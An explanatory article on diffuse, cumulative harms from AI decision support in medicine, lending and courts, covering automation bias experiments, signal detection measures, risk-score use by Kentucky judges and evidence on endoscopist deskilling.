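# Slow, widespread harms from AI decision support, and why product testing misses them

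## What are diffuse, cumulative harms, and what does testing for failures look for?

Decision support is software that flags, scores or recommends while a person or an institution formally decides. Doctors use it to read scans, lenders to score borrowers, police forces to direct patrols, and judges to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. This software can do harm slowly even when it makes no more mistakes than its maker promised, but most of the worry about it concerns mistakes, such as a wrong flag or a crash.

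In an invented example, a screening clinic buys a program that marks suspicious spots on scans. The maker promises that it will mark 90 of every 100 cancers, and it does so every month. Before the purchase, the clinic's radiologists found 80 in 100. In their first month with the program they find 96, because they still search the whole image and catch six of the ten cancers that the program misses. Over the next two years they learn that unmarked scans are nearly always clean, so they spend less time on them and find only two of every ten that it misses. The clinic's total falls from 96 to 92. The program has not changed, nobody has broken a rule, and no patient can show that her cancer was one of the four that the radiologists would once have caught.

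Experiments are needed to show whether real users drift like this. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to rely on it. Repeated good experiences increase reliance, and severe errors are too rare to reduce it again. Their paper is a perspective article and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

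American medical law uses a narrower term, "clinical decision support". In 2016, Congress exempted some software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and devices, explains which clinical decision support functions qualify. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. The clinic's program is decision support in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the exemption.

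### What counts as a failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, and a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Similarly, the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, defines a device failure as a device not performing or functioning as intended, including any deviation from its performance specifications.

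Failure-based testing looks for discrete malfunctions or wrong outputs and passes a product when they are rare enough. The tester decides what the right output would be for each of many cases, runs the product on them, counts how often its output differs, and compares that count with a limit. The clinic's program passes on the day of purchase and again two years later, because both times it marks 90 in 100, as the maker promised.

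The clinic's decline could still be counted as a failure. Avižienis and colleagues let a "system" include people and organisations, and they count it as a failure when the specification itself described the system's function badly. If the specification covered the whole reading room and required "96 in 100", the slide to 92 would be a measurable failure of the service. But someone has to write that specification, and a maker who is selling a program will usually specify only the program.

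### Diffuse, cumulative, both or neither

A harm is diffuse when it spreads over so many people or decisions that it is small or impossible to prove in any single case. A harm is cumulative when it grows with repeated use or exposure. Harms are often both, but they can be one without the other.

Suppose a lender's scoring software sets its cut-off slightly too high from the first day, so that one sound applicant in 200 is wrongly refused a loan. This harm is diffuse because no applicant can tell whether she is the one. It isn't cumulative, because the risk to each new applicant stays the same even as the total of lost loans rises. Now suppose a country doctor relies on a diagnostic program for ten years and can no longer read a heart tracing without it. This harm is cumulative because it grew with use, but it isn't diffuse, because it affects a single person whom an examiner could test in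 an afternoon. The radiologists' decline is both diffuse and cumulative. The harm from a dosing program that recommends ten times the right dose for one patient on one night is neither.

Diffuseness matters mostly because it weakens accountability. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that companies file for investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to the information environment, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Their explanation is that this second group of harms falls on everyone, so no single person can hold the company to account. A missed cancer is a smaller and more specific harm, but a patient who cannot show that hers was one of the four cannot hold the company to account either.

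Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessment neglects harm that builds up through individually acceptable outputs, but they also warn that repetition alone does not prove harm. People who use a tool every day may be learning from it. An assessor has to name an adverse outcome in advance and then examine whether it follows from use. In the clinic, the harm is the extra missed cancers, not the shorter time spent on each unmarked scan, which may be a sensible way to save time.

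Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, apply a similar idea to medicine. They define accumulative risk as harm from repeated small shifts in diagnosis, triage, clinician behaviour, training or workflow, not from a single catastrophic failure. They suggest it might arise through routes such as automation bias, lost skill and correlated vendor failures, and treat each as a hypothesis for hospitals to monitor. Both authors declare company interests.

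### Crashes, hidden defects and misuse

A crash is easy to distinguish from diffuse, cumulative harm because it happens at a particular time and place. A hidden defect is harder to distinguish because it can also do damage for years before anyone notices. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause of an error a fault, and they call a fault dormant until it produces an error.

Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit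 forced them to inspect the software. The harm was wide and lasting, but it came from a specific programming error, and correcting the calculation would stop it, whereas a software fix would not restore a radiologist's lost habit of searching scans that an AI tool left unmarked.

Misuse requires someone who uses the software to do harm, and the clinic has no such person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to sorting every AI risk into accidents and misuse, because both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is Europe's railways before 1914. On one reading of the history, interlocking timetables forced governments into all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to widen the war, though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute this reading. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were mostly worried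 about nuclear deterrence and cyberwar, but their point also applies in a reading room, where a program changes what it is reasonable for a busy person to do.

### The six mechanisms in CSET's classification

Hoffmann gives the most useful account of how AI harm comes about, identifying six mechanisms. The account is based on a close study of more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, and was checked against a random sample of 200. Three of the mechanisms involve intent: harm by design, such as apps made to produce fake nude images; misuse of a system built for something else; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional and matter more for decision support.

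**AI failure** covers errors, malfunctions, falling performance and biased output. **Failure of human oversight** means that a person who was supposed to catch the system's bad output didn't catch it. **Integration harm** comes from a system that works as intended but is used in a setting it doesn't suit.

A British visa scandal involved two separate failures, one in the software and one in the people overseeing it. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sent a stand-in to their English test. Over three years the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, a rate that everyone involved should have questioned. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they did so for more than half of the tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations based on those results. Hoffmann observes that such biases are hard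 to see in one decision but plain across many, and that nobody seems to have examined the decisions together.

Oversight can also fail because of legal pressure, as well as psychology. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of opioid misuse. Its maker describes the score as information only. But many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore follow the score, and some patients in real pain go without pain medication.

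ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, is the clearest case of integration harm. After Chicago adopted it, officers went out on about 70 such alerts a day, twice as many dispatches as before. A 2024 evaluation found that officers took longer to reach emergency callers and were less likely to make an arrest. This could have happened even if the detector made no errors, and it harmed callers who had no dealings with the system.

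AI failures account for 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. The sample doesn't show the true balance of harm, because news coverage favours striking events, as Hoffmann says, and the report excludes harms that never take the form of discrete incidents, such as the effect of overreliance on education. The classification therefore describes the clinic correctly, as an oversight failure around a program that works, but gives little evidence of how common such clinics are. Bias is also hard to classify. Hoffmann counts it as an AI failure, but a tool can meet its overall target while most of its errors fall on one group. Whether a tester calls that a failure depends on whether anyone wrote separate targets for each group.

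### Worse than what, and for whom?

According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it.

Whether the clinic's program is harmful depends on the baseline and on which patients are counted. Without the program, the radiologists would find 80 of every 100 cancers. With it, they find 92, even after two years of slackening, so patients as a group are better off. If the radiologists had kept using the program as carefully as in the first month, they would find four more, so patients are worse off by that comparison. The effect also differs between patients. Of the ten people whose cancers the program does not mark, the radiologists alone would have found six and now find two. Four people are therefore worse off than if the clinic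 had never bought the program, while sixteen others are better off.

Philosophers dispute how to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a causal account that differs from the counterfactual one roughly in cases where changing the action would have left the person's outcome the same. Decision support produces such cases. Suppose one bank's software wrongly refuses a borrower, and every other bank's software would have refused her too. She would have been no better off without the first refusal, so on the counterfactual account the first bank did not harm her, though on a causal account its refusal can still count as harm.

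Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker propose tracking the probability that a patient encounter involving AI ends in an adverse outcome of a given severity, adjusted for how sick the patients were. They say this figure does not show the share of harm that the AI caused unless someone pairs it with a valid comparison.

### Measuring detection

Experiments on decision support mostly report a few quantities. The hit rate is the share of real problems that people catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases they wrongly flag. Assisted performance is how well people do a task with the tool, and unaided performance is how well the same people do it without it. A study can report a gain in assisted performance and a loss in unaided performance for the same people. Testing the software alone doesn't measure either change.

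Hit rates mislead when they stand alone, because a reader who flags every scan catches every cancer. What researchers usually want to know is how well someone can tell problems from sound cases, apart from how readily that person raises an alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each case produces an impression of some strength in the observer's mind, that real problems produce stronger impressions on average, and that the observer says "yes" above some cut-off. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

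d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve. The middle of the curve is z(0.50), which is 0, and z(0.05) is about −1.64, far to the left. A reader who catches 50% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64.

A program might raise that reader's hit rate to 80%. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ rises to about 2.5, and the reader has become better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. If false alarms rise to 21%, d′ is 1.65, almost the same as before, and the reader has only become more willing to say "cancer". Among 10,000 people of whom 50 have the disease, this second change finds 15 more cancers and raises the number of healthy people flagged from about 500 to about 2,100. Finding those cancers might be worth the extra false alarms.

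Percentages of correct answers hide this. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes two people in a memory test who both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in how much evidence they require before saying "yes". One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% and 50%. Averaged over old and new items, they score 84% and 74% correct, so the first person wrongly appears to have the better memory.

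Calculating d′ requires test cases both with and without cancer, and a small correction if someone makes no false alarms or misses nothing. It also assumes that both kinds of case vary equally around their averages, which is often untrue of real data. Wixted says a more robust measure for applied work is often the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off. Like any single figure for a whole population, d′ can stay the same while errors shift from one group of people to another.

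### A descriptive category

"Diffuse, cumulative harm" describes a pattern, not an established legal or technical standard, and no inspector can certify a product as free of it. Even incident databases define what they collect differently. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both databases it used define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says its own count of slow harms is probably too low for much the same reason.

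Researchers have studied three kinds of harm that fit this pattern. The first is changed judgement. People follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, which psychologists call automation bias. The second is a loss of skill through disuse (deskilling), or a failure to gain it because the tool did the work that would have taught it (upskilling inhibition). Switching off the clinic's program for a week would help to distinguish changed judgement from lost skill. If the radiologists went back to finding 80 cancers in 100, they had only been looking less carefully. If they found 70, they had probably lost some of their ability to find cancers. The third is the uneven distribution of errors. The program leaves ten cancers in every 100 unmarked, and its specification would be the same if all ten were in women with dense breast tissue.

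## How do automated suggestions change people's judgement?

A suggestion can change a decision on a tool's first day in use, before anyone has had time to lose a skill. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. Pilots, radiologists and judges face roughly the same problem. They have formed a view or are about to form one, a machine suggests another, and checking the suggestion takes time.

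*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard synthesis of early experiments on two phenomena that psychologists had mostly studied separately. Automation bias concerns the mistakes people make with decision aids. Complacency concerns how people monitor automated systems such as autopilots, and it appears when other tasks compete for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Both affected experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second reader does not guarantee an independent judgement.

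### From the suggestion to the decision

The most obvious mistake is to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% they gave patients unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

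*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a starker experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. Each scan came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't carry over to a working tool that errs rarely, because there was no real product and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Rarer errors might make radiologists more trusting.

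People can also miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, which is an error of omission. They can do so without believing anything false. Suppose a program screens scans from 10,000 people, 50 of whom have cancer, and marks 90% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy scans. It marks 45 cancers and about 500 healthy scans, and leaves five cancers among some 9,460 unmarked scans, or about one in 1,900. A radiologist with many scans to read and little time will sensibly spend most of it on the marked ones.

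She may also change how much evidence she wants before she calls something cancer. The reader in the earlier example catches 50% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, which gives a d′ of 1.64. If the absence of a mark makes her stricter, she might flag only 1% of the healthy scans that the program left unmarked. Since z(0.01) is −2.33, the z of her hit rate on unmarked cancers becomes −2.33 + 1.64, or −0.69, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 25%. (This assumes that the cancers the program misses are no harder for her to see than the rest.) She can tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, but she now misses three in four unmarked cancers instead of one in two. On marked scans, she becomes readier to say "cancer". Some adjustment is right, because a marked scan has a one-in-twelve chance of containing a cancer and an unmarked one has almost none. The harm comes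 from adjusting too far, and she can't learn from any single scan how far is too far.

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it. The researchers had expected this less in experienced clinicians than in laypeople.

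People who commit to an answer first can still be misled by an AI's suggestion. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, and then saw an AI estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, 29 times from a wrong answer to a right one and 38 times from a right answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches (about 7% of assessments) more frequent, but it seemed to push the resulting estimates further from the truth.

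Repeated alerts also change people's behaviour. In the screening example, eleven of every twelve marks are false. People who see such alerts all day start to dismiss them faster and with less thought, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. This is partly learning, since an alert that is usually wrong deserves less attention, and partly habituation, the general tendency to respond less to a repeated signal, whether or not the next one is worth reading. The same program could therefore make a radiologist too trusting of unmarked scans and too dismissive of marked ones. Its maker could reduce the fatigue by raising the threshold for marking a scan, but then more cancers would go unmarked.

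### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained to use AI would still follow a chatbot's mistakes. Their trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output.

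The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each of two groups and gave everyone 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Both groups could use ordinary medical references and, if they chose, advice on each case from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group's advice had no errors, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the other group's advice for three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the AI's advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

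The score measured reasoning as well as the final answer. Physicians named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed up to three next steps, according to the plan in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), from Lahore University of Management Sciences. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

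The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points.

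The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the trial tested how doctors respond when they are shown a mistake, regardless of how often models make one. The result therefore remains relevant even though newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

The trial has two more important limits. All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the training was not enough to protect them, but not whether it helped. They also all had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than having no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

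### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

One objection to the trial by Qazi and colleagues is that wrong information from any source might have had the same effect. A doctor who receives a mistaken note from a respected consultant, or looks up a misprinted dose in a textbook, will also do worse. The researchers gave both groups advice from ChatGPT and varied whether it was right, so they could not measure the effect of the source.

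The objection is correct about the trial's design. The physicians followed wrong automated advice, which is automation bias if the term describes only behaviour, but the trial provides no evidence that they followed it *because* it was automated. The same is true of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

A control group given human advice would help separate the effect of automation from the effect of bad information. Researchers could give four groups of doctors the same six cases. Two groups would read sound advice, one under ChatGPT's name and the other under an experienced colleague's. The other two would read the flawed advice under the same two names, with identical wording. Suppose the errors lower doctors' scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name. If the drop is also 14 points under the colleague's name, the doctors are reacting to bad information. If it is only 6 points,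 the other 8 are an effect of automation. The drop might even be larger under the colleague's name, if doctors trust colleagues more than software. A fifth group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Using identical wording would isolate the effect of the name but exclude any effect of style. Chatbots write fluently and confidently, which might make their errors more persuasive than those in a colleague's hurried note. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

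Whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to confident advice from anyone matters less to patients than to psychologists. A mistake in a widely used model can reach thousands of doctors, while a consultant's mistaken belief reaches only the people who ask that consultant. A control group that got its advice from a person would be more useful for choosing a remedy, because warnings about AI will deal with only part of the problem if doctors defer to any confident advice.

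### Warning lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested one kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Each physician evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate and significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations without the warning.

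The other group also saw two cues, or "nudges". One was a line giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light rating the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the researchers asked three models from different companies to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%.

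According to the trial's abstract, physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A cue beside the advice at the moment of decision therefore seems to do some good, even though Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, however, so the benefit may be small.

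The researchers wanted physicians to match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice, but the headline result pools sound and flawed recommendations, so it cannot show whether they did. A gain of 7.6 points could mean that physicians did about 15 points better on the three flawed cases and no worse on the others. It could also mean that they did 20 points better on the flawed cases and 5 points worse on the sound ones, because the warnings made them suspicious of all advice. A hospital whose model is usually right would gain from the first pattern but could lose from the second. General suspicion raises the average score in this example because half the advice is wrong. If one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the same pattern would add 1 point to the average from the flawed cases and subtract almost 5 from the sound ones. The registration lists a comparison by colour of light among the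 secondary aims, which would help to distinguish the two patterns, but separate results for right and wrong advice would do so more directly.

The light is also a second automated suggestion. If all three models make the same mistake, the light turns green and the physician has one more reason not to check the recommendation. The trial consisted of a single session, so it couldn't show whether physicians would stop noticing the orange light after seeing it hundreds of times a month.

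### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model in addition to their usual resources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, against 74% for the other physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who could use it missed most of the improvement it could have offered. Distrust may not be the only reason, since some physicians may not have known how to prompt it well.

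Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both excessive and insufficient trust in AI among the same physicians. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it based each answer on. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

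In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right. The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these (64%). In another 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians gave up their answer in 17 of these (35%). Those 17 are 2% of all 736 decisions, a share that understates how readily people yield to a mistake because most of the 736 gave them no chance to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. The rate of about 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* is also too low for this purpose, since it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

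Physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they thought at least one cited passage supported it. They took good advice 77% of the time when they saw support, compared with 34% when they saw none. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none, though these two estimates rest on only 23 and 25 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found the answer convincing first and judged the citations more favourably as a result.

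When a doctor ignores a correct suggestion, the patient is no worse off than if the hospital had never bought the tool. But the hospital may have paid for it assuming that doctors would follow correct suggestions.

### Kentucky's judges

These experiments lasted a session or two, so they cannot show how people behave after years of using a tool. Court records cover a longer period. In Kentucky, judges deciding on bail receive a prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. A 2011 law required judges to consider this risk assessment, and Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* traced the law's effects through more than a million criminal cases.

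Judges changed how they set bail, but released only slightly more people. *Roadblock to Reform*, a brief from a legal organisation called the American Constitution Society, calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the presumption of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time.

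More than half of this small initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reported, and Stevenson told the magazine that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found something similar in Virginia, where judges used risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but the judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

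Judges had paid attention to the recommendations before the effect faded. Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, using a change in the system's recommendations that left the predictions judges saw unchanged. Decisions changed with the recommendations, so judges were responding to being told what to do as well as to information about risk.

One possible reason judges returned to their old habits is the feedback they get. They hear when a released defendant is arrested again, but they never learn which of the people they kept in jail would have caused no trouble. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, so the judges weren't obviously wrong to drift back. Whether they were wrong depends on how much extra crime one would accept to keep fewer people in jail before trial.

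The institution around the tool matters as much as its users' psychology. Kentucky had no oversight of how judges used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them, according to The Intercept. By contrast, doctors who consult NarxCare, the opioid risk score, fear for their licences if they depart from it. Even within one court system, some judges follow the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely, the American Constitution Society notes. An evaluation in the first six months would have overestimated the lasting effect of Kentucky's scores. An early evaluation in the invented clinic would also have overestimated the benefit, in that case because radiologists later came to rely on the program more and stopped the extra searching.

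### Why each decision can be defended

In 23 decisions, a physician started with the right answer but judged that CORA's citation supported a wrong one. The physician switched to the wrong answer in 15 of them. A hospital that investigated one of those 15 would find that the physician had thought about the case alone, read the cited passage and judged that it supported CORA's answer. It would also find that CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated its citations saw support, so a rule telling physicians to reject such answers would cause far more mistakes than it prevented.

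The same defence works for the other changes. A radiologist who looked only briefly at an unmarked scan can point out that the chance of cancer was one in 1,900. A pharmacist who dismissed an alert can show that most alerts of that kind are false. A Kentucky judge who ignored a recommendation can cite the discretion the law gives judges, and one who followed it can cite the score. None of them has broken a rule, and each is right most of the time.

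An investigator who reviews one file at a time will keep finding that people acted reasonably. To find the harm, investigators have to collect many cases in which the correct answer is already clear and count how often people abandoned it, or failed to reach it, after seeing the tool's suggestion.

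## Do experienced professionals lose skill?

Deskilling is harder to reverse than inattention. A warning or a slower schedule might get a radiologist to properly search scans the program hasn't marked, but if she has lost the ability through disuse, she will need retraining. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a radiologist who has got used to searching less may keep doing so for a while after the program is switched off.

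### How skills fade

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles to measure how much skill people lose without practice. In these studies, people learned a task, went without practising it, and then took a test. Immediately after training, the loss was practically zero. After more than a year without practice, it was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of the original group.

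Skill at cognitive tasks, which involve perception, problem-solving and decisions, faded faster than skill at physical tasks, which depend on strength and coordination. Accuracy faded more than speed. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted curves to these results. The curves show loss that is fast at first and then levels off, with half of the eventual loss coming within about 48 days for cognitive tasks and 106 days for physical ones.

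A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports about skills with a physical component. After about 6.5 months without practice, people had lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training. They had lost half of the gain in speed after about 13 months.

This research is a poor guide to specialists who use AI, even though reading a scan, a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, looks like the kind of skill that fades fastest. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data that Arthur and colleagues analysed. Arthur and colleagues also report that the best protection against forgetting seems to be overlearning, meaning practice that continues after a person has become proficient, and a doctor with decades of experience has had plenty of it. Most importantly, the people in these studies stopped practising completely. The analysis even excluded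 studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads. A doctor with an AI tool still sees patients and looks at images, and may work without the tool on some days. The research gives good reason to expect a skill to fade if a tool takes it over entirely, but much less reason if the doctor still uses the skill every week.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence about specialists and AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool marks possible growths on the screen in real time. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

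In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that adopted an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to allow for doctors getting used to it. Nineteen endoscopists carried out the 1,443 examinations compared. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

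Before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked with the tool off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved.

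The size of the fall varied a lot. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues mention that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of more ordinary results to follow unusually high ones. That would explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it would explain the fall in the overall average only if the doctors as a group had been lucky in the first period.

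In a supplementary analysis of examinations with the tool *on*, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This is also below the 28.4% they found before the tool arrived, though the difference could be chance. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points.

They suggest that such trials may have overestimated the benefit. If doctors who use AI on some days search less well on days without it, a trial comparing those days will make the tool look better than it is. At the Polish centres, this comparison would show the adenoma detection rate rising from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, although the same doctors had a rate of 28.4% before they started using AI. But a simpler explanation for both low rates is that the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

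### Different patients or less effort?

The patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. The later group also included more men, though, which should have raised the detection rate.

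Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but their model only separated patients under 60 from the rest. They did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains, and says the study doesn't make clear whether random assignment by date applied to every later patient examined without AI. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation among the possible explanations.

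The study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Shorter times would suggest the doctors were hurrying or making less effort. If the times had stayed the same, a change in the patients or a real loss of skill would be more likely.

Some other measures did not clearly fall. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the confidence interval just includes no change. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider these results hard to reconcile with real skill loss.

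That is probably too strong. The number of adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did, though the estimate is less precise. Advanced adenomas tend to be large, so a doctor who searches less carefully would still find most of them. A better argument against deskilling is that in patients who had at least one adenoma, the doctors still found about 1.9 on average. A doctor who has become worse at searching should also miss some second and third adenomas. But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest fall in this average too.

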